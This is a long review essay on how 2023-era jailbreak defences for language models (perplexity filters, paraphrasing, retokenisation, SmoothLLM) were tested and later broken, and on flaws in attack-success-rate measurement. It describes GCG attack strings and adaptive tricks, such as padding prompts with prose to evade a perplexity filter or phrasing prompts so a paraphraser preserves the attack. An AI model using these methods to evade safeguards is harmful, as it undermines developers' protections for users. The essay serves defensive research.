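# How weakly tested early defences shaped research on jailbreaking language models

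## Why a jailbreak defence is hard to test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A language model first learns from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is dangerous or abusive. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't remove the knowledge it has already learned. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still be able to explain it, and people who write jailbreaks look for a wording, or a string of characters, that gets it to do so.

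During 2023 several research teams proposed simple defences against jailbreaks and reported that they stopped nearly every attack, mostly in tests against one kind of attack. Other researchers used these results as reference points when designing later attacks and defences. Whether the early results misled the field depends first on what such tests can establish, which is less than the reported percentages suggest.

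A jailbreak defence is hard to test partly because of why jailbreaks work. An early analysis, *Jailbroken* (2023), traces them to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can exploit conflicts between these aims. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, so it can understand requests in unusual forms that the training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) points out that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to fit the patterns in that data. Nobody can list in advance every unusual form a request might take, so no test can cover them all.

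### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response counted as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the usual calculation. Take n harmful requests and allow the attacker up to K responses to each. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, then labels the responses. Let s stand for 1 if the judge counts at least one response to a request as harmful, and for 0 otherwise. Then

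attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Attack success rate counts the requests on which an attacker succeeds, not the individual attempts that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who fails 99 times on a request and succeeds on the hundredth try gets the same score as one who succeeds on the first. If each try independently works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, ninety tries raise that chance to about 60%.

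Comparisons of jailbreak success rates can mislead when the methods get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method against the Llama 2 13B chat model and 31% for an established rival. The study's own method had drawn 392 responses to each request, while the rival had drawn only one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time, so the two figures measured different things. On their account, a success rate estimates a quantity that depends on the judge, the choice of requests and the threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. The rate may therefore change even when the model does not.

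The losing method in that comparison was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the attack researchers built the first defences against. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced it. Until then, people had devised most jailbreaks by hand. GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, that makes the model comply when added to a request. The search needs full access to a model because it uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. The request stays in plain language, but the added string generally looks like gibberish.

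To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues assembled AdvBench, a benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues still drew on in 2026. It has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. For the behaviours, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, and Zou and colleagues acknowledged that judging this may require a human. With a string tailored to each behaviour, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 behaviours against the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56 of 100 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single string built on 25 behaviours did better on Llama, succeeding on 84% of behaviours not used to build it.

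The attack strings drew attention because they also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. The researchers tried several strings on each of 388 behaviours and counted a success if any string worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

### Why a low rate is only a lower bound

The last of those figures measures how often strings made for other models happened to work on Claude 2, not how safe Claude 2 was. Zou and colleagues noted that an extra preparatory step could raise the success rate on Claude models. They also ran a small experiment on GPT-3.5, in which one of them took the behaviours on which the automatic attack had failed and spent at most 30 seconds on each, rewording the human-readable part of the prompt. Nearly all of the reworded prompts worked.

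A model's vulnerability is the share of harmful requests for which some attack within the threat model succeeds. A tester tries only a few of those attacks. Trying another can add successes but never remove any, so the measured rate is at most the true one, provided the judge does not mistake harmless responses for harmful ones. If the tested attack succeeds on 2% of requests and an untried attack succeeds on 90%, the defence stops 10% of attempts by a capable attacker, not 98%, and the tester cannot tell this from the 2% result.

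Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much success rates vary within a single family of attacks, which teach a model a private code and then pose the request in that code. They ran 36 settings of the attack on 100 harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting succeeded on 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, but at least one setting succeeded on 43% of them. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 16%, 81% and 100%. A tester who tried only one typical setting would therefore have greatly underestimated how many requests the attack could succeed on, and other families of attack might succeed on more.

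Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judging procedures found a success. With a hundred responses per request, the procedure that used a language model as judge found a success for half of the requests. That figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers had not checked this judge against human labels and some of the responses were incoherent, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

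In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. The mean of a few hundred sampled cases is enough to estimate average performance, but sampling can easily miss the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers search for such inputs, which ordinary users might never enter.

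### Attackers who know the defence

Many defence papers rely on static evaluation, which tests the defence against a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of it. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one made after the defence has been fully specified, by an attacker who uses everything known about it and is limited only by the threat model.

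For some defences, the result depends almost entirely on whether the test uses stored attack strings or an attacker who adapts to the defence. A perplexity filter, a defence proposed in 2023, blocks prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as gibberish. Stored GCG strings are mostly gibberish because the search that produced them did not optimise for readability. A filter may catch nearly all of them, but that result doesn't show how well it would stop an attacker who deliberately writes readable prompts.

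The case for assuming that an attacker knows how a defence works is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and they allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for every input meet both conditions, so long as the attacker is assumed to know how the defence draws them. A fixed random offset added to every output fails the second condition because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

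A defence that only stops strings copied from the internet may still do some good, since plenty of real attackers are lazy. Carlini and colleagues partly accept this argument. They write that a defence's purpose should shape its evaluation, and that critics must stay inside the threat model its designers stated, so beating a defence by means it never promised to resist does not refute it. But they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they call resistance to such an attacker "necessary but not sufficient". A static test therefore seems to support only the claim that a defence blocks certain known attacks, which may still be useful, and not the claim that the model is now hard to jailbreak.

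### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers already knew in 2023 that defences were hard to test. For a decade they had studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They had proposed many defences, and other researchers had broken most of them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting adversarial images. They tested each against an attacker unaware of the detector and one who knew it completely, adding an intermediate case where that was informative. Six of the ten did markedly worse than their designers believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. All ten failed against an informed attacker. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten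 digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector too, the attack succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion to the images.

Two other cases in that study are particularly relevant to language models. One detector flagged images whose internal features looked statistically unlikely, an idea similar to a perplexity filter. On a set of small colour photographs, the altered image scored as more likely than the original 80% of the time. Another detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and looked for disagreement between the runs. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They worked out why their search was failing, changed the quantity it was optimising, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attack, the defence would have passed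 an adaptive test.

By the following year, designers routinely claimed that their defences were robust against informed attackers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". Standard attacks on images follow a gradient, much as a walker finds a valley by going downhill. A defence can spoil the gradient, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable slope. The search then fails even though images that fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable slope with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

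One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack, over a larger range of random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it over the whole range, and accuracy fell from the reported 32.8% to zero. Two defences with more modest claims held up. Both trained the classifier on attacked images. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy and the other kept 15%, the second against smaller changes to the images. GCG also follows gradients, so it too can fail against a language-model defence because an innocent-looking part of the defence disrupts them.

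According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen peer-reviewed defences from the field's three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented every one. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one that beat an earlier defence without working out what would beat their own. The new attacks needed no new tools and were generally simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They noted that some of the underlying ideas might still improve robustness, but the thirteen papers lacked evidence of this.

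Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote all these studies, described this experience to AI alignment researchers in a talk entitled *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In Carlini's view, some nine thousand papers on adversarial examples had made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. As an example, Carlini took a defence published that year at a top computer-security conference. Under its designers' own attack, the classifier's accuracy rose from 92% to 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 5%. Carlini acknowledged that this was a single anecdote, but progress by the best defences had also levelled off over the preceding four years.

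Carlini feared that language models would bring a "repeat of what happened in adversarial machine learning, but worse". Tests on images have a clear criterion, the correct label, and a standard way to search for failures. For language models, nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise, and text comes in discrete tokens, which makes gradient search much clumsier. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) also argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models and broke them all, which suggests that the fear was well founded.

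After the talk, a questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend than images because there is much less room to vary it. Carlini thought that was possible. Carlini could tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, but said of testing a language-model defence, "I don't think anyone in the world knows how to do this".

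## The perplexity filter and paraphrasing results of 2023

Within weeks of GCG's release in July 2023, researchers were testing the perplexity filter, an obvious defence against its gibberish strings. In August, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested it on more than a thousand GCG prompts in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. In September, Neel Jain and colleagues tested it alongside three other simple defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Both papers first appeared as preprints.

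In both studies a filter caught nearly every GCG prompt. Jain and colleagues also tried to build attacks that got past theirs, and mostly failed. They thought such defences might therefore work better for language models than they had for image classifiers. Their evidence supported only the narrower conclusion that the best search method available in 2023 struggled to produce attack strings that also looked like ordinary text.

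### How the filter scores a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. For a text of t tokens, with p₁ the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second and so on,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t )

If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A text of less probable tokens scores higher.

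Suppose a harmful request is 15 tokens long, each with a probability of one in ten, and a filter blocks any prompt with a perplexity above 50. The request has a perplexity of 10 and passes, so the model's own safety training has to refuse it. An attacker then adds five gibberish tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000. In powers of ten, each of the 15 ordinary tokens contributes 1 and each of the five gibberish tokens contributes 5. The total is 40 over 20 tokens, an average of 2. The perplexity is therefore 10², or 100, and the filter blocks the prompt.

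Because the score is an average, a long prompt can hide the gibberish. If the same five tokens follow 95 ordinary ones, the total is 120 over 100 tokens, so the average is 1.2 and the perplexity is about 16. The prompt passes the filter even though the five tokens are as strange as before.

Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately and blocks the prompt if any one of them scores too high. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives the same reason for using one, that a long instruction can dilute a short suffix, and writes the score as a maximum. For a window of w tokens,

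windowed perplexity = the largest value, over all starting points j, of exp( −(ln pⱼ + … + ln pⱼ₊w₋₁) / w )

With a window of ten tokens, the worst stretch in the example contains five ordinary tokens and five strange ones. Its average is 3 and its perplexity is 1,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. But a rare name or formula also counts for more in a short window, so the windowed filter needs its own threshold. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes setting the threshold by the share of harmless prompts that the filter may wrongly flag, such as 0.5%. Jain and colleagues found that the windowed filter's success depended heavily on the lengths of the attack string and the window.

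### Ordinary prompts that look like attacks

Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code on 67 harmful requests for 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor and collected 1,407 prompts. They measured each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some that still contained the string of exclamation marks from which the search starts. Those scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, and the researchers excluded them as harmless.

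Alon and Kamfonas then measured the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, which included conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Some of these prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores often came from very short prompts, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. They concluded that a plain perplexity threshold would block too many legitimate users.

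Their remedy was a classifier that used two features, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. GCG adds a long string to a complete request, so its prompts are both improbable and fairly long, whereas most of the ordinary prompts with huge scores were very short. The researchers compared detectors by a measure called F₂. It combines recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

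F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula weights recall more heavily because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. On prompts held back from training, a threshold of 400 scored 83.3%, and a threshold of 1,000, almost exactly the best single value, scored 87.2%. The classifier scored 94.2%. It flagged 355 of 359 GCG prompts, and its score implies at most a few false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts.

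The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which were ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity. Excluding them raises the F₂ score to 99.1%, so they account for almost all of the classifier's remaining error.

Alon and Kamfonas listed this failure among their contributions on the first page and repeated it in their conclusion. They also warned that they had used GCG only with its default settings, that the scores might shift if an attacker ran it for longer, and that they lacked data on how people really use chatbots. They acknowledged that if attackers could write strings as fluent as human text, a perplexity defence "would not be relevant to that kind of attack". They did not mention that length is a weak signal against an attacker who knows about the classifier, which was trained on the length of GCG prompts from one configuration, because the attacker can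 choose another.

### Four baseline defences

Jain and colleagues worked with open models of about seven billion parameters. They built their GCG strings on two of them, Vicuna and Guanaco, with the same computing budget as Zou and colleagues, which Alon and Kamfonas give as 513,000 model evaluations across the two models. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench. The filter therefore passes every unaltered AdvBench request and is meant to detect only added text.

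Both the plain and the windowed filter caught essentially all the GCG prompts. They also flagged roughly one in ten of the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection for comparing chat models. Alon and Kamfonas, summarising the same results, put the average at about 7%. Either rate would be a problem in a real service, where attacks are rare. If a service received a million prompts a day, of which 100 were attacks, a filter that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest would block about 70,000 harmless prompts, or 700 for every attack.

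The second defence was paraphrasing, in which another language model, here ChatGPT, rewrites each prompt before the protected model receives it. The hope is that the rewritten prompt keeps the request but not the attack string. The third defence, retokenisation, keeps the wording but changes how the text is split into tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". An attack string depends on a particular sequence of tokens, so randomly changing that sequence may stop it working. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For retokenisation, it uses the setting that worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

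| Model | Plain request, no defence | GCG, no defence | GCG with paraphrasing | GCG with retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 | 52 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 | – |
| Falcon-7B | 78 | 70 | – | 78 |

The evaluation behind these numbers searched each response for about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted the attack as successful if none appeared.

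On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the effect of the attack string. It helped Alpaca only slightly, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Part of that small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes recognised a harmful request and declined to rewrite it. Some of the protection in this test therefore came from the safety training of a second, stronger model. Paraphrasing also made the models less useful, lowering performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and somewhat more for Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it.

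Retokenisation was less effective, roughly halving GCG's success on Guanaco and cutting it by a third on Vicuna. It also made Vicuna nearly twice as likely to comply with harmful requests that had no attack string, from 6% to 11% in that experiment. Jain and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests only in their usual tokenisation. The Falcon results are weak evidence about the defence, because the attack string was built for other models and had made Falcon slightly less compliant even before retokenisation.

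The fourth defence was adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by including them in its training data. The two image defences that survived re-testing in 2018 both used this method. Because a single GCG string can take hours to generate on several processors, Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. This barely helped against GCG, whose success rate stayed at 95% or 96%. They also tried a harsher variant that trained the model away from harmful answers, but discarded it because the resulting models repeated a single word. The experiment left open whether training on GCG strings themselves would work.

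### What the adaptive test could establish

Jain and colleagues went beyond a purely static evaluation by also asking how an attacker with full knowledge of each defence would respond. Many defence papers would have omitted this step.

To attack the perplexity filter, they changed what GCG searches for. The original search looks for a string that makes a compliant opening, such as an agreement to help, as probable as possible. The gap between the current string and that goal is the loss, which the search tries to reduce. They added a second term for the perplexity of the string itself:

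total loss = (1 − α) × loss for compliance + α × loss for perplexity

At α = 0, the search is ordinary GCG. As α grows, it gives more weight to plausible text and less to breaking the model. It did not do both well at any of the values tested. According to Alon and Kamfonas, the windowed filter still blocked 80% of these adapted attacks.

This was a real adaptive attack, aimed at the right weakness. It usefully shows that somebody who downloaded GCG in September 2023, added a perplexity term and ran it with the standard compute budget would have had little success. But the result covers only one search method. Low-perplexity strings that jailbreak these models may be very rare, in which case the filter is strong, or they may be common but hard for GCG to find.

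Three months earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, had devised a way to tell such explanations apart. They first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare output, so they knew each problem had a solution. Then they ran the leading text-search methods of the time on the same problems. The better method solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens, which should have made the task much easier. Because these methods missed most of the known solutions, their failure to find an attack on a model couldn't show that none existed.

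Carlini and colleagues also attacked language models that accept images. An attacker can adjust an image's numerical values finely, whereas text offers only a choice among separate tokens. Their attack succeeded every time on all four systems, so inputs that made these models misbehave evidently existed, and an attacker could find them once the search became easy. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break models that take only text, and GCG did so the following month. They had tested only weaker methods than GCG, so the 11.1% does not apply to it, though their reasoning does. Jain and colleagues cited this work but did not run a comparable check on their own search.

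The results also don't show that text is easier to defend than images. The text defence was weak, like the image defences broken in earlier research, but it had only survived a much weaker search. Jain and colleagues knew this. They wrote that an attack on an image classifier may need a single gradient evaluation, while an attack on a language model took thousands.

Their other adaptive tests were weaker or produced results unfavourable to the defence. They attacked retokenisation with strings built from single characters, which the defence cannot split further. These strings worked no better overall than those from ordinary GCG. But the researchers had generated them with the defence switched off, so the search did not account for the random splitting. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an attack on a randomised defence should average over the randomness.

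Their attack worked against paraphrasing. They used an open model as the paraphraser and searched for an input that it would rewrite into a chosen attack string. In their printed example, the model returned the string exactly. They reported no success rate, but concluded that existing search methods "seem up to the tasks" when the attacker has full access to the paraphraser. They thought the attack would be harder without that access.

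### How much they claimed

Jain and colleagues presented their defences as baselines, simple methods that later researchers could compare their own against, and called the study "only a jumping-off point". They wrote that the weakness of text search "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They considered the most important open question to be whether someone could build a much better search method, which they acknowledged would put language models back in a position like that of image classifiers.

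Filtering and rewriting had, however, worked much better than in research on images, which they found "surprising and, we think, worth taking away for the future". They also objected to the field's usual standard for judging defences, arguing that research on images had concentrated too long on attackers with full access to a defence. Commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to the secrecy of their models, and an attacker who must run thousands of evaluations for every string may give up. They proposed measuring attacks on language models by the amount of computation required.

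A defence that makes every attack take a hundred times more computation is worth having even if it can be broken, but it only restrains attackers who search for their attacks by computer. The hand-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data took almost no computation to try, and they got past the classifier every time. Secrecy doesn't help much against them either, since text with low perplexity under one language model will probably have low perplexity under another. Jain and colleagues came close to this point when they observed that a truly adaptive attacker would get around a narrow defence by choosing a different kind of attack, and that with language models this might only require a different search method.

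Both 2023 papers gave careful readers enough information to judge how much the results showed. The comparison with images was more misleading, because it encouraged readers to treat a failed search for attacks as evidence about the nature of text.

### The Purple Problem

Six months later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon University tested several of these defences on a deliberately trivial task. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), they defined an unsafe output as any that contained the word "purple".

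They chose this rule to separate two ways a defence can fail. A developer must first define unsafe output, using written rules, labelled examples or a classifier, and then enforce that definition by training the model, screening its inputs or checking its outputs. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the definition may have missed that kind of advice, or the enforcement may have failed. With real harms it is hard to tell which happened, because nobody has a complete definition of harm. With "purple" the definition is perfect, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

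Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word, and trained three open models to avoid it. Training raised the rate at which the models avoided the word on test questions from between 11% and 15% to 100%. GCG strings then lowered that rate to between 0% and 3.5%.

Kim and colleagues next gave the models proper adversarial training, which Jain and colleagues had found took too much computation, by adding GCG strings to the training questions. The retrained models resisted every new string made against their earlier versions, but when Kim and colleagues ran GCG on the retrained models themselves, avoidance fell to 8.7% or less. For one of the three models, the attack succeeded only after they removed the standard chat formatting during the search. Retraining therefore made attacks require more computation but did not stop an attacker willing to use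 it, which is consistent with Jain and colleagues' emphasis on computing demands. On one model, the search went from 500 steps and a string of 100 tokens to 2,300 steps and 300 tokens.

They also placed a perplexity filter and a paraphraser in front of the trained models. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which each system avoided the word, first against stored GCG strings and then against attacks adapted to the defence.

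| Model | Filter, stored strings | Filter, adapted attack | Paraphraser, stored strings | Paraphraser, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.2 |
| Vicuna | 100 | 6.7 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Llama-2-chat | 100 | 24.2 | 99.6 | 17.9 |

Neither of these adapted attacks needed a better search method. Kim and colleagues beat the filter by putting enough ordinary prose in front of the prompt to dilute the attack string's effect on the average, as in the worked example above. Almost all the resulting prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. Jain and colleagues had searched for a string that was itself plausible, which is much harder than getting past a filter on the whole prompt. Kim and colleagues beat the paraphraser, ChatGPT, by wording the prompt so that ChatGPT would leave the attack string alone. They did this without any search against ChatGPT,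 whose internals they could not see. This was close to the case that Jain and colleagues had expected to be harder.

A model trained for less than an hour to avoid a colour word is a poor substitute for a commercial model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the study's percentages would not transfer. Kim and colleagues also went too far in writing that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop their attack, because they tested only the score of the whole prompt. Their attack string was still gibberish, and a windowed filter like the one Jain and colleagues had already published would have scored that stretch separately. Even a rule against suspiciously low scores would have worked on their data, at least until the attacker used less padding.

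Their most practical finding for defending models in general was about filtering outputs. A program that deletes any response containing "purple" solves the problem whatever the attacker writes. They showed that the same method works on a published benchmark for toxic language, which measures toxicity with an automatic scorer. They ran that scorer on each response and replaced those it rated toxic, which cut the measured toxicity of five models from between 32% and 92% to zero without lowering their scores on a reading comprehension test.

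A perfect score of this kind shows only that the filter and the judge share a definition of harm. A different classifier, built to judge jailbreaks, rejected 64% of one model's answers to harmless reading questions when used as the filter. Better enforcement can't fix a definition that poor. Screening prompts by perplexity is even further removed from any definition of harm, because it detects improbable text, which is only a symptom of one way of causing harm.

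### What the filter still catches

Later tests support the original detection result for the kind of attack that Jain and colleagues built the filter to catch. In 2025 *LatentBreak* reported that a perplexity filter with a ten-token window reduced the success of GCG and three other established attacks to nearly zero, while an attack designed to keep prompts readable retained much of its success. The test used stored attack strings that had not been adapted to the filter.

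Later results have been less favourable to scoring a whole text at once. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which concerns malicious documents planted where an AI system will retrieve them, found that repeating the planted text once brought its perplexity below the average for clean documents. In *SoK* (2025), Wang, Ji and colleagues survey defences and list both 2023 filters as early methods that work only against GCG-style attacks with unreadable strings.

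Perplexity filters still miss hand-written prompts like those that defeated Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a windowed perplexity detector on 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, using six recent open models and five thresholds. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The total somewhat overstates the evidence because the same 100 prompts recur throughout, but nobody had adapted those prompts to the filter. They were ordinary jailbreaks of a type that had circulated since before the filter existed. Pratap and colleagues called the outcome "a deployment failure rather than a design failure", noting that the filter's inventors had predicted it.

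## SmoothLLM and the limits of its guarantee

A perplexity filter works because GCG strings look like gibberish. In October 2023, a month after Jain and colleagues posted their baseline study, four researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed SmoothLLM, a defence that exploits another weakness of these strings, which usually stop working when a few of their characters change. In a preprint, they reported that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on seven models, and they gave a mathematical guarantee, which the filters lacked.

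The guarantee follows from the assumption that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Later measurements showed that this is only roughly true of GCG. There is little reason to expect it of a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences, which a model can still understand despite a few typing errors. The abstract of the journal version, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025), no longer mentions a guarantee.

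### How the vote works

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a method for protecting image classifiers. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. SmoothLLM uses random typing errors as the noise, which are meant to break an attack string but leave the request legible enough for the model to recognise and refuse it.

The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. It runs the model on every altered copy, but never on the original prompt. A judge labels each response as a refusal or a jailbreak, and the defence returns a randomly chosen response from those with the majority label. Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of change. Swaps replace characters at scattered positions, patches replace an unbroken run of characters, and insertions add new ones.

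The judge is a list of refusal phrases that came with the GCG code. Any response without one of these phrases counts as a jailbreak, even a good answer to a harmless question, so people who ask such questions normally still get an answer. The researchers scored their main results with the same list, so both the defence and its evaluation would have counted a response that apologised and then complied as a refusal. When the researchers changed 20% of the characters in a prompt, models often replied that it was a jumble of unrelated words, and the judge also wrongly counted those replies as jailbreaks.

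### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues call an attack string k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. A jailbreak needs more than half of the votes, so the defence holds if at least half of the copies fail. For an even number of copies,

protection = the sum, over t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

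where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the formula adds up the chances that exactly five copies fail, exactly six, and so on up to ten. If α is 0.8, protection is about 99%. If α is 0.3, it is about 15%. Extra copies make the second case worse. With twenty, protection rises to 99.9% when α is 0.8 but falls to 5% when α is 0.3, because a larger vote settles more reliably on whichever outcome is more likely.

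α depends on how many of the random changes land in the attack string. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the attack string. Swapping 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the string. If the string fails after eight changes, α is about 0.8 and ten copies give the 99% protection above. If it fails only after eleven, α drops to about 0.22 and protection to about 5%. The defender can compensate by changing more characters, but that also garbles the request.

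The published formula for α contains a counting error. The chance that exactly i changes land in the string depends on the number of ways to choose i positions from the whole string. Both the 2023 preprint and a June 2024 revision instead count the ways to choose i positions from the changed characters. Taken literally, the formula puts α below one in ten thousand in the example above, which would mean practically no protection. The charts show high protection, so the researchers presumably used the correct count to compute them. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), a later paper on the same guarantee, gives the correct count.

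Other certified defences assume less about the attack. For images, randomised smoothing guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, however the attacker found that change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, a preprint from 2023, offers a guarantee of this kind for text. Its erase-and-check method deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added at most five tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions with up to five tokens deleted is the original request. The defence works whenever the filter recognises that request as harmful, even if random character changes would not have disabled the added tokens. But if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, a 60-token prompt has nearly six million versions to check. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who rewrites the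 request instead of adding to it.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested SmoothLLM's assumption directly on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model drafts and refines readable jailbreaks. As they changed more characters, the success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with patches, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes = 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

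which gives about 10% after ten changes and never falls below 4%. With swaps, the curve levels off at about 1%. Some of the remainder may come from judging errors or from requests that the model would have answered anyway, but the strict assumption does not fit the data.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced SmoothLLM's original assumption with a weaker one, that a string with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. In their worked example, an organisation that accepts an ε of 5% for GCG on Llama 2 would set k at six, and ten copies would give at least 95% protection. They call the original assumption "overly conservative". That is fair for small changes, which often break an attack, but the assumption is too optimistic for large ones.

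Kumarappan and Mehrotra's version still relies on averages over stored attacks. Suppose one attack string in twenty works however many characters are changed, and the rest always fail once six are changed. The measured ε is then 5%, and the formula gives almost complete protection. But the vote never stops that one string, so an attacker can keep reusing it. They assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that PAIR would need a higher k than GCG.

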